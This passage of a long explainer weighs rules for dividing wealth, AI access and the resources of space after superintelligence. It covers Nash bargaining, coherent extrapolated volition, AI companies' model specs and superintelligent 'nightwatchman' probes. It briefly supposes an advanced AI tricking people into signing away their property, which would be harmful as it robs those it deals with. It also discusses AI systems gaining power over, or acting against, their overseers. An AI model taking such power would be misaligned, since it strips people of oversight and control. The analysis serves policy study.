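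Still, fame, unlike a moon, can't be taxed, and if ageing ends, the people who earn it could be alive to enjoy it.

Status needn't depend on a single ranking. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns discusses "Nosedive", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which everyone competes for the same personal rating. She doubts that a world where human presence is scarce has to look like that, since people can admire different things. With thousands of separate rankings, many more people could be near the top of one. The best amateur violinist in a town might care very little how she ranked by wealth.

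### When status and wealth convert into each other

People can turn status into money when they have discretion over something others want. Officials who can choose which firm gets a contract can sell that choice, but they have nothing to sell if they must apply a published formula.

Reputation also earns money today because quality is hard to judge. Patients pay more for a famous surgeon partly because they can't assess her work, and investors rely on introductions because they can't study every start-up. An AI that could check everybody's record would make reputation worth less. But reputation might be worth more if AI also produced many convincing fakes, because people would want to deal with someone they already trusted.

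Wealth buys advantages through lawyers, tutors and publicists, and cheap AI weakens some of these advantages more than others. Someone who wants a valid will needs only good free advice, and a billionaire can't get a will that is any more valid. In a lawsuit, the same advice may not be enough, because the other side can pay for better help.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work in the case, and a rich company buys 99 units of work while the neighbour can afford one. The company wins 99 percent of the time. If AI then gives each side another 100 units free, the company's chance falls to 66 percent. To get back to 99 percent, it would have to buy about 9,900 units, a hundred times as many as before. So free legal help protects the neighbour well in disputes over his fence or his benefits, but much less when the company has enough at stake to pay for the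 extra work or can get the law changed.

Rich people have also bought admiration by giving money away. A new library would impress nobody in a town where any resident could have robots build one, so a donor would have to give something still scarce, such as a Vermeer, a stretch of beach or a lot of her own time.

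## Rules a superintelligent system could use to divide resources and access

However rich the world became, people would need a way to decide who got the best beach, the Vermeers and the largest data centres. Even if they could rely on a superintelligent system to make these decisions by whatever rule they chose, they would still have to choose the rule.

In a hypothetical economy of three people, a magnate owns 90 units of wealth, a surgeon owns 9, and the surgeon's neighbour owns 1. AI then raises the total from 100 units to 1,000. The table shows some ways to divide the new total.

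| Rule | Magnate | Surgeon | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Existing holdings, after 5 percent goes to equal payments | 872 | 102 | 26 |
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Auction, using existing money | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Bargaining from present holdings | 390 | 309 | 301 |
| Bargaining, if the magnate could seize 800 | 867 | 67 | 67 |

In every row, all three people end up richer than they were, because the total has grown so much. The rows differ in how much each person's share depends on their old fortune.

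### Criteria for a very rich world

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try not to take sides between egalitarians and defenders of property. They argue that if superintelligence is coming, people of any politics should take three concerns about distribution more seriously: universal benefit, epsilon-magnanimity and continuity.

The argument for universal benefit is that people who bear the risk of the transition should share in the gains. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be in danger if the transition went badly, and nobody will have asked her permission. Bostrom and colleagues think fairness therefore entitles her to part of the gains if it goes well. They don't specify how large a part, but their argument gives no reason to pay the magnate ninety times as much as the neighbour, because both their lives were at risk.

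Epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. A society is epsilon-magnanimous if it satisfies any aim that few people object to, once this takes only a tiny fraction of its resources. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that world output would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, about six doublings, for 5 percent of it to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. They argue that in such a rich world it matters most that a society gives something. If 0.1 percent of a country's output could end poverty abroad, going from nothing to 0.1 percent would do far more good than going from 1 percent to 10.

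Continuity means keeping enough order for people to make agreements and rely on them, and avoiding needless upheaval in who has what. Wealth could become more concentrated, or it could pass to different people, which Bostrom and colleagues call permutation. They don't predict either, but they think extreme versions of both are more likely during an AI transition than at other times. They acknowledge that some people will value continuity only because they expect to lose from upheaval.

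Dividing everything in proportion to existing holdings does well on continuity but badly on the other two criteria for anyone who starts with nothing, because they would still get nothing. Adding a small equal share for everyone fixes this and takes little from the magnate. If 5 percent of the total is divided equally, each person gets about 17 units, and the other 950 are divided in proportion to existing holdings. The magnate gives up 28 of his 900 units, and the neighbour's total rises from 10 to 26.

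### Existing holdings and equal shares

When everyone's holdings grow by the same factor, nobody loses anything and no official has to judge who deserves what. People also made plans expecting to keep what they owned. But the magnate gets 810 of the 900 new units, and he may have done nothing to produce them except own the right assets when advanced AI arrived. This rule gives earlier wealth as much weight as possible, whether its owner worked for it, inherited it or got it by fraud.

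Equal division gives earlier wealth no weight. The magnate gets 333 units, nearly four times what he had before, though the rule sounds like robbing him. He would have less than before only if the total grew to less than 270. He loses his place at the top, and he might mind that more than the units he forgoes, since the best beach goes to the highest bidder.

Equal division also requires someone to decide who counts as a person. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem for voting. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves quickly, so if every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections. Equal shares would have the same problem. If the magnate used his wealth to move his mind onto a computer and make 97 copies, there would be 100 claimants, and he and his copies would collect 980 of the 1,000 units. One remedy they describe for voting is to make each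 parent split its vote with any mind it creates, so that the family's total stays the same. Splitting shares this way would stop the magnate, but it would also leave ordinary children from large families with less.

### Greatest total welfare and need

A utilitarian would choose the division that produces the most total welfare. If everyone benefits from resources in the same way, and each extra unit helps less than the one before, that means equal shares, because moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one raises the total until both have the same amount.

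But people might not benefit in the same way. Suppose welfare grows with the logarithm of a person's resources, and the magnate has altered his mind so that he gets twice as much welfare as the others from the same resources. Total welfare is then

$$2\ln x_M + \ln x_S + \ln x_N$$

where the $x$'s are the amounts that the magnate, the surgeon and the neighbour receive. It is highest when the magnate has 500 units and the others have 250 each. If welfare grew in direct proportion to resources, even a 1 percent advantage would entitle him to all 1,000. The philosopher Robert Nozick called somebody like this a utility monster. The rule officially ignores earlier wealth, but the magnate could have used his to pay for the alteration.

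Dividing by need means first giving people what they require for a decent life. If the neighbour is ill and his treatment takes 50 units, while the other two need 5 units each, meeting everyone's needs takes 60 units. Few people would object to this in an economy of 1,000, but a very rich society would need another rule for most of its wealth, here the remaining 940 units. People would also have reason to exaggerate their needs, and a superintelligent system could check their claims only by learning a great deal about them. Earlier wealth either doesn't count or counts against its owner, since the magnate could pay for his own treatment if he fell ill.

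### Auctions, lotteries and rewards for conduct

An auction gives each item to the highest bidder. If the three people spend all their existing money on 1,000 identical units of energy, at a price of 0.1 each, they get 900, 90 and 10 units, the same split as dividing by existing holdings. For an indivisible item such as the best beach, an auction favours the magnate even more. He can get the whole beach by bidding slightly more than 9, the most the surgeon can bid.

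Earlier wealth would not affect an auction in which everybody received the same number of special tokens to bid with. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island this way, using clamshells as money. Somebody who loves the sea could bid for the shore and somebody who farms could bid for the fields, and in the end nobody would prefer another person's purchases to their own. The auction keeps the main advantage of a market, which is that people with different tastes get different things. It works less well for people with disabilities, who need more resources to have the same quality of life.

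A lottery suits goods that can't be divided and that many people want equally. If the three people each have one ticket for everything, each has an expected share of 333 units, but two will get nothing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that upheavals can resemble two different lotteries. In one, people have tickets in proportion to their wealth, so the magnate has a 90 percent chance of winning. In the other, everybody puts their position into an urn and draws one at random, so the neighbour has a one in three chance of drawing the magnate's 900. But they say that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, rather than a few poor people swapping places with the rich.

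A system could also reward people for how they behaved before or during the transition. If it judged that the neighbour had done twice as much as each of the others to make AI safe, it might give him 500 units and each of them 250. The promise of a reward could encourage good behaviour now, but only among people who believe it. This rule would also give great power to whoever defined good conduct, since a ruler could define it as loyalty to himself.

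Rewarding conduct would favour the old rich if the system measured the size of donations, because the magnate can give away 10 units and the neighbour has only one. If it measured sacrifice, the neighbour could do better by giving away half of his unit.

### Bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that people who bargain should choose the agreement that gives the highest product of their gains. Each person's gain is the difference between what they get from the agreement and what they would have without one. If people value resources linearly, the rule is to maximise

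$$(x_M - d_M)(x_S - d_S)(x_N - d_N)$$

where each $d$ is what that person would have if the talks failed. With a fixed total, the product is highest when all the gains are equal.

Suppose the economy can grow only if all three people cooperate, and otherwise they keep their 90, 9 and 1. If they agree to cooperate and split the 900 new units equally, they end up with 390, 309 and 301. The magnate's share falls from 90 percent to 39 percent. His share would be about 85 percent if the total grew only to 110, and about 34 percent if it grew to 10,000. Bargaining dilutes old wealth when the gains are large, because the magnate can't get them without the others and has to split them equally.

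Now suppose that if the talks fail, the magnate can seize 800 units, the fighting destroys the other 200, and the others get nothing. An agreement saves those 200 units, which are split equally among the three, so the magnate gets about 867 and the others about 67 each. Under Nash's formula, he gets more because he could rob them, even though he never does. The surgeon's old savings no longer give her any advantage over her neighbour.

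If courts protected every fortune and all of them grew tenfold, the neighbour would have only 10 units, which is less than he gets under this threat. The magnate would have 900. He would get the same amount by relying on his army if it could seize exactly 850, so he should prefer the law unless his army can seize more than that.

The magnate also might not need anybody's cooperation. If each person's machines can multiply their owner's fortune tenfold on their own, the three end up with 900, 90 and 10 even if they refuse to bargain. An agreement would add nothing, so old wealth wouldn't be diluted. This is close to Laine's worry that under full automation, owners will no longer need workers and will have no economic reason to share.

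Bargaining also tends to favour people who are less desperate. If everyone's welfare grows with the logarithm of their resources, Nash's rule divides the 1,000 units into about 537, 279 and 184, starting from the same present holdings as before. Even a poor deal would make the neighbour many times richer, so he has more reason to accept one than the magnate, who can hold out for better terms.

### What people would want on reflection

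In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people understood the situation better. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him. Someone who knew what Fred wanted and where the diamond was would conclude that he "would want" box B.

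For harder questions, the AI would need a detailed model of each person's mind. It would predict how people's wishes would change if they knew more, thought for longer, became more like the people they want to be and had spent more time growing up together. It would then look for the wishes they would still share, which are called their coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just count votes, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 percent. He also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If its predictions are too uncertain or people's wishes contradict each other, he wants it to stop and ask for help or shut down safely. He accepts that humanity might not want anything coherent.

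CEV gives no figure for the three people, because nobody knows what they would agree on. If all of them, on reflection, wanted the neighbour to have enough to live well, the AI would make sure he did. If the magnate still strongly objected to equal shares after years of hypothetical reflection, the three would have no shared wish about them, so the AI might do nothing and the magnate would keep what he had. The caution that protects people from a mistaken AI could therefore also protect existing wealth. This would help real billionaires much less, because there are only a few thousand of them among eight billion people. Yudkowsky worried that too much caution would make his starting rules hard to improve, and wanted a strong enough consensus to be able to rewrite them completely.

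Existing wealth gives nobody a larger say in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Neither does building the AI, because Yudkowsky says programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. He imagines someone called Dennis who thinks it is fair for Dennis to own the world. To stop people from asking for the world personally, Yudkowsky would cross out their own names from any advice they give him. This test is too weak for dividing wealth, because a magnate could propose giving most to "whoever already has most", which would benefit him just as much without naming him.

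CEV also guarantees nobody a right to anything. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of people remained selfish even on reflection, they might vote to leave out the other 20 percent. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting rules, because he might choose the wrong rights and would be imposing his choice on everybody. He expects humanity would probably add one itself. He also suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the system off, but could not change it.

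The judge would have a hard job, since even a good outcome would contain something shocking to people alive now. Yudkowsky's examples include humanity abandoning private property, which he offers as an illustration of how strange the future might look, not as a forecast. A saver who trusted CEV would still have to accept that possibility.

An AI that gave each person their own wish would first have to determine where one person's resources ended and another's began, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. Yudkowsky's own objection is that a collective system could later give people complete control over their own lives, whereas a system that began with separate individuals could not change the rules between them. He intended CEV as a temporary way to find out what arrangement humanity wants, and expected that something else would probably replace it.

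### Access to AI

The rules should treat access to AI separately because people can use it to get more of everything else. A better AI helps its user invest, win lawsuits and influence politics much more than a second house helps its owner buy a third.

A system that sells access divides it much as an auction would. If it sold 1,000 units of computing power and people could pay only with money they already had, the magnate could again get 900 units, the surgeon 90 and the neighbour 10. Prices discourage waste and give people a reason to build more data centres. But the magnate could use his extra access to earn more money, then buy more access in the next round.

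An equal quota would give each person 333 units. If the neighbour can sell his, he might sell 300 to the magnate and live well on the money, but he would then be at a disadvantage if the two went to court. If selling is illegal, the neighbour might use only 50 units and leave the rest idle while a hospital runs short. The magnate could also pay him to ask the AI questions on his behalf, and preventing this would require monitoring how people use their AI. Even with equal computing power, access would still be unequal if the magnate could run a better model on his share.

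The remaining option is to ration access by something other than money. Medical research could come before entertainment, or people might have to pass a background check before an AI would help them with dangerous viruses. Such rules are hard to avoid for dangerous abilities, because being rich doesn't make anyone trustworthy. If they governed all access, they would be difficult to agree on and easy to abuse. A rich person might lose their advantage to a poorer person with a friend on the committee that decides who qualifies, so status could replace wealth without making access any more equal.

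Everyone might need some access to AI before the other rules could work fairly. Lermen warned that an advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they own. A neighbour with no AI of his own might lose his 301 units that way the day after getting them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved the deal. Giving everyone a basic AI adviser would probably protect the neighbour's share better than making it slightly larger.

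A company that is the only supplier can take back even a generous quota. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want the most advanced AI to remain available to many parties, both within and between countries. They also suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

### Who would choose the rule

The three people would disagree about the rule. The magnate does best if resources are divided according to existing holdings, and the neighbour does best with equal shares. The surgeon also gets far more from equal shares than from existing holdings, so a majority would vote for equal shares if those were the only choices.

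People voting on the amounts themselves might never settle on a division. The surgeon and her neighbour could vote to replace equal shares with 500 for each of them and nothing for the magnate. The magnate could then offer the neighbour 600 and keep 400 for himself, and the surgeon could make a better offer to either of them. Whoever decides which proposals are voted on, and when the voting stops, could largely determine the result.

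People might agree on rules more easily before they know who will win. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. A thin veil exists today because nobody knows exactly who will build superintelligence, or when or where. Suppose each of the three people had an equal chance of ending up with 900, 90 or 10 units. If their welfare grows with the logarithm of their resources, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 93 units, so all three should prefer a guaranteed 333.

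Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. So they should favour some form of insurance that guarantees them a minimum of both resources and control over their own affairs.

The veil argument is less persuasive to people who can already guess where they will end up. An AI company's founder has a much better chance of getting the 900 than a nurse does, and might reasonably refuse the insurance. More people will be in the founder's position as the leading projects pull ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

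### What AI companies have told their models

AI companies are already choosing whom their models should obey and when those models should refuse. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values, none of which is a principle for dividing wealth: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

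OpenAI does set out an order of authority. It writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow. A rich user has no more authority over the model than other users but can pay for more of its work.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Model Spec that conflict with the idea behind CEV. OpenAI warns that a model would undermine human agency if it privately decided "what future society should choose". The model may help people think about what they would want on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. Yudkowsky would let an AI act on such predictions when enough people's wishes agreed. OpenAI wants people to make the decision themselves, which is safer if the AI predicts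 badly but leaves more power with whoever is giving the instructions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) takes a similar position. It opposes a future in which a few people control AI or get most of its benefits. But OpenAI regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. A model following these instructions shouldn't redistribute the magnate's 900 units because it thinks this would be fairer.

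The system should also obey the law. Mowshowitz finds that the rules with the highest authority, which developers and users can't override, now place more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. Since the law protects property, a system that obeyed it would in practice divide wealth according to existing holdings, minus taxes. If a parliament voted for equal shares, the system should help carry out the new law.

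OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets a few absolute limits, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. It rules out using the company's models for severe harms such as acts of violence. That should prevent the magnate from using a model to seize 800 units by force, though perhaps not from getting them through lobbying and clever contracts.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 includes fairness and the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh against each other. Anthropic also hopes people will share the economic benefits of AI widely, but it doesn't specify what anyone should own or how large a share they should get.

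Anthropic is firmer about power, and forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. If every capable AI followed this rule, the magnate in the bargaining example couldn't credibly threaten to seize 800 units. His share would fall from 867 to 390, provided he still needed the others' cooperation.

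Much would depend on what Claude considered illegitimate. Anthropic tells it to look at whether people gained power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they acted openly. Someone who openly bought shares until they owned 90 percent of the economy might pass all three tests.

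## Proposals for dividing the resources of space

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in our galaxy. Nobody owns the resources beyond Earth. If people divided them equally, each share could be far larger than the largest fortunes on Earth today. If they divided them in proportion to existing wealth, or let whoever arrived first keep them, today's owners could extend their lead almost without limit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Space governance* that early work on the rules could matter because nearly all of humanity's future might lie beyond Earth. It also thinks it is less clear how to make a difference here than in its top recommended areas.

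### What space law allows

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim the Moon or any other celestial body as its territory. The treaty is less clear about private owners. In *How do we settle the final frontier?*, Salter (2026) suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. But the treaty also makes each government responsible for what its citizens do in space, and many lawyers conclude that a government can't hand out land it isn't allowed to claim.

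In space, extracted materials are easier to own than land. A 2015 US law lets American citizens keep what they extract from an asteroid or the Moon. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, also allow extraction. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries have signed the accords and 13 have joined a rival lunar station project, though only five countries have ever landed on the Moon. The distinction between owning materials and owning land matters a lot when a company digs up a few tonnes of ice, but hardly matters if its robots can take apart a whole asteroid.

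On 3 November 2026, President Trump declared the solar system open to "a permanent presence by American citizens". Dinner (2026) reports in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity'* that he asserted a right to develop and settle it under American law. Smith (2026) writes in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* that Trump's aspirations extend beyond the solar system. The proclamation doesn't change the treaty, but any country can leave it with a year's notice.

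Without a new agreement, the first to arrive might take most of the valuable resources in space. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode from the research group Forethought, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. An early start would bring scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and factories that use material already in space rather than material launched from Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use unowned resources in the solar system to prolong a temporary lead in technology. If that company were SpaceX, its shareholders would do very well and people without shares would get nothing.

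### Inheritance Day

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested giving everyone alive on one chosen day an equal share of all the unowned resources of space, permanently and with the right to sell it. This would happen only once, so people would provide for their children out of their own shares, and thrifty families would do better than wasteful ones.

Around 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann took up this "Inheritance Day" in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* as an answer to the loss of human work. They argue that people who can no longer earn a living from their skills will need capital instead. Taxing existing owners to provide it would provoke opposition, whereas giving away things that nobody owns yet takes nothing from anyone.

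They also prefer it to homesteading, in which people gain land by occupying and developing it. Suppose an asteroid is worth $100 million and ten companies each spend $10 million racing to reach it. One company gets the asteroid, but together they have spent everything it was worth. If the asteroid had a clear owner from the start, companies would not need to race for it, and the owner could sell it to whoever had the best use for it.

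Most people have no experience of managing capital. Peterson and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone a small share of space's resources immediately, with the right to trade it, and holding most of the rest in a trust that would release it gradually, as rich parents do for children too young to handle an inheritance. Their model for spreading ownership is Poland, where the government put much of its industry into competing investment funds and 27 million people received vouchers for them. Each fund took main responsibility for modernising particular firms, which should give small owners more protection than most Russians had after voucher privatisation.

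Nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be. A star ten light years away is worth more to most people than an identical one a billion light years away, but how much more depends on how patient they are. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but dividing all of space fairly among eight billion people is much harder. Peterson and colleagues think these details matter less because there is so much to share. They quote the investor Jaan Tallinn, who calculated that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive.

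The choice of date would matter more. Anyone born after it would get nothing except through their parents, so family wealth would still make a big difference to them.

### The scheme in *AI 2040*

Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a more detailed scheme in July 2026 as part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026) explains that the group moved the discussion of space into an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies weird.

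Readers who have described the epilogue and supplement agree that everybody receives a claim to part of space, which they can sell. One commenter on *AI 2040* estimates each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach, or roughly a galaxy. The supplement considers making owners wait before selling, though it calls even a waiting period somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing 10 percent of all resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. If each date were ten times as far away as the one before, the tenth and last release would come in ten billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe will have put most of the galaxies now reachable from Earth out of reach, so the later gaps would presumably have to be shorter.

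One of the plans in the epilogue gives 10 percent of resources to people who behaved altruistically. Each person's reward depends heavily on how many qualify. If everybody on Earth divided the other 90 percent equally and one person in a thousand qualified as an altruist, each altruist would get a total of about 112 times an ordinary share. If one in ten qualified, each would get only about twice an ordinary share. A small group of winners would give people a strong incentive to behave altruistically before the transition, but an equally strong one to appear altruistic to whoever was judging.

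Equal claims would also give huge territories to people whose values others find abhorrent. The scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere, but acknowledges that an advanced AI might have to work out exactly what those words cover. One commenter still objected to giving fanatics, religious or secular, large parts of the universe. Another replied that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives, and that few settlers would keep the same dogma for thousands of years. But a believer could tell an obedient AI to keep him faithful, and others might copy him to prove their loyalty, so beliefs might last much longer than they ever have.

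### How Earth wealth could buy up the sky

An equal start might not last if people can sell their claims. Take the earlier economy in which a magnate owns 90 units of wealth, a surgeon 9 and her neighbour 1, and give each of them a third of space. Suppose each wants to keep the same fraction $s$ of their total wealth in space and the rest in things on Earth, and they trade until they do. Each person then ends up with

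$$\text{share of space} = (1-s)\times\text{share of Earth's wealth} + s\times\tfrac{1}{3}$$

| Fraction of wealth people want in space | Magnate | Surgeon | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 90% | 39% | 31% | 30% |

If people care little about space, claims to it are cheap and the magnate can buy most of them, but if they care about it more than anything on Earth, claims are so expensive that he can buy few with his old fortune. Nobody cheats in any of these cases, and all three prefer what they end up with to what they were given.

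The commenter who estimated everyone's share similarly doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy the claims of more than a small minority, since even people with only a mild interest in their galaxy would want something for it. Some might keep theirs to be worshipped there. People in the scenario also wouldn't have to sell their claims to eat because, according to Alexander, governments pay a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

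That is a good reason to expect few sales at first, but a weaker reason to expect few sales ever. A distant galaxy will produce nothing for millions of years, so impatient people have a lasting reason to sell to patient ones. Rich people may also want to hold a larger fraction of their wealth in space than poor people do, because they already have what they want on Earth. If the market stays open for thousands of years, the most persistent buyers can keep buying, and the descendants of people who sold their galaxies won't be given new ones.

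### Claims that nobody could sell

Later in July 2026, the online critic who expected people who owned more galaxies to live longer responded to *AI 2040* with two proposals for preventing permanent inequality in space. He thought the scenario was better than at least 95 percent of the futures he expected and said he would be grateful for it. But he objected that *AI 2040* treats a permanent underclass as tolerable because everyone in it would be rich by today's standards. In his view, the poorest would die far sooner than others because of who happened to own what when AGI arrived.

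He also thought the prospect of lock-in would do harm before AGI arrives. People who expect to keep for ever whatever they hold at that point have a reason to take reckless bets and to fight safety rules that might delay their profits. He noted that the supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will compete for position instead of reducing risk. He doubted that the reward for altruists would help much, because frightened people would rather accumulate wealth than behave well in the hope of a reward.

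His first proposal is to give everyone a share and forbid them to transfer it. They couldn't sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. American law already has rules like this. People can't sell their kidneys or sign away their Social Security benefits, and some trusts stop beneficiaries from handing over their future payments. The critic cites the Russian vouchers as an example of what happens when people are free to sell.

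One objection is that this blocks trades that would benefit both sides. The neighbour might much prefer a house by the sea now to a galaxy he'll never visit. The critic replies that people can't sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly, and that selling a share that determines how long someone lives is similar. He also expects nearly everyone to find some use for their resources, even if they only have machines mine them and send the output home.

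That last suggestion creates a problem for the ban, because a neighbour who may sell his galaxy's output could sell all of it for the next million years, which is almost the same as selling the galaxy. The law would have to limit how far ahead people could sell output, and courts would have to recognise disguised sales. A milder rule could let people exchange one space claim for another of similar size but not for assets on Earth. Neighbours could then swap inconveniently scattered stars, but the magnate couldn't use his old fortune to buy them. Somebody who wanted the house would still be unable to trade a space claim for it.

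### Leaving most of space for later

The critic's second proposal is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light years now, even if politics requires giving existing owners more of them. A future competition or civic process would allocate the next 1,000 light years, and so on outwards.

This would concede much less to existing wealth than it may seem to. The first region contains about ten million stars, at most about one in ten thousand of those in our galaxy. Even if the magnate got 90 percent of it, people would have nearly everything left to divide. But he could use his nine million stars to prepare for the next round, perhaps by improving his own mind. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this, and hopes people could correct each round's mistakes before the next.

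A temporary agreement may also be easier to reach. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them, as in the early years of the satellite organisation Intelsat. Intelsat's first agreements were interim, which helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and these took effect four years later.

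One reader's first thought was that people would cheat by copying themselves before each round, or by having many children and secretly shaping them to share their parents' aims. The critic suggested treating all copies of someone as a single claimant, much like the rule that a parent must split its vote with any mind it creates. He added that forcing children to adopt one's aims would violate their rights. Treating copies as one claimant works well for a copy made last week, but badly for one that has lived its own life for a thousand years and no longer agrees with the original about anything. If copies never become separate claimants, some people could have no share of their own because they began as copies. If copies do become separate claimants after enough time, anyone willing to wait could gain extra shares by making copies early.

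Inheritance Day mostly avoids this problem because copies made afterwards get nothing, but it also excludes every other newcomer. Any scheme with later rounds has to decide who counts as a new person, and the magnate can afford to exploit whatever rule the scheme adopts.

### Enforcing property across light years

The surgeon's shares are worth something because a court near her can enforce them. If she owned a galaxy and someone seized it, the news might take millions of years to reach her, and any help she sent would arrive even later. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that enforcement in space must therefore be local and prevent violations, because nobody could punish them in time. A radio message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. A footnote in the essay cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication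 delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia.

The proposal develops a remark in the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. After the probe arrived, the nightwatchman would

1. stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony, partly by monitoring heavy industry and new AI systems,
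2. stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe, and
3. let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it.

Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant owners, who would find it very hard to check on each other. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy broke a contract with someone on Earth, the person on Earth might keep honoring it for two million years before finding out. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes, so the system could in principle redistribute some wealth as well as protect it.

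Besides theft, Forethought worries that without rules, settlers might burn up whole stars to send their probes slightly faster than their rivals'. It might also be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that this could be done deliberately. Preventing it would require an almost perfectly reliable system. If people settled 100 billion star systems and each nightwatchman had a one in a billion chance of failing, about 100 would fail. That many failures might be tolerable for theft, but even one could be too many for vacuum decay.

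If every nightwatchman were identical, one bug could affect them all. Using many designs would limit the damage from any one bug but make it more likely that at least one design had a serious flaw. With 100 independent designs and a 1 percent chance of such a flaw in each, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 percent. Forethought accepts that this trade-off is unavoidable.

A bad set of rules could also last almost for ever. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, for instance after a universal vote, but some colonies will eventually be too far away to receive them. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the universe's expansion had moved the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to others. Until then, colonists would live under heavy surveillance, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom.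 Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

The nightwatchmen would protect today's owners' property better than anything ever has. They would enforce an unfair division as effectively as a fair one, so the choice of what to enforce would matter far more than any tax law does now. The critic's later rounds of allocation would depend on them even more than a one-time division would, because something would have to stop the first owners from taking the unallocated stars early.

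There is little reason to hurry that choice. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe we can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so waiting a thousand years would put only about 0.00002 percent of it out of reach. A commenter under *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes using some of that time for experiments inside the solar system. People would receive ten times their current resources, see what went wrong, and then increase them tenfold again. On the commenter's count, they could do this about seven more times before reaching their full share of the Sun's energy. Keeping everyone in the solar system that long would be difficult, and if even one fast probe left without a nightwatchman, any sent later might never catch it. A related proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, is to build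 a nightwatchman on Earth first, as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

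## What the question means for saving and spending before the transition

People could wait a thousand years before dividing up the galaxies, but a surgeon with $10,000 to spare has to decide this year whether to take a holiday or invest the money. A simple formula compares a dollar saved until after the transition with a dollar spent now:

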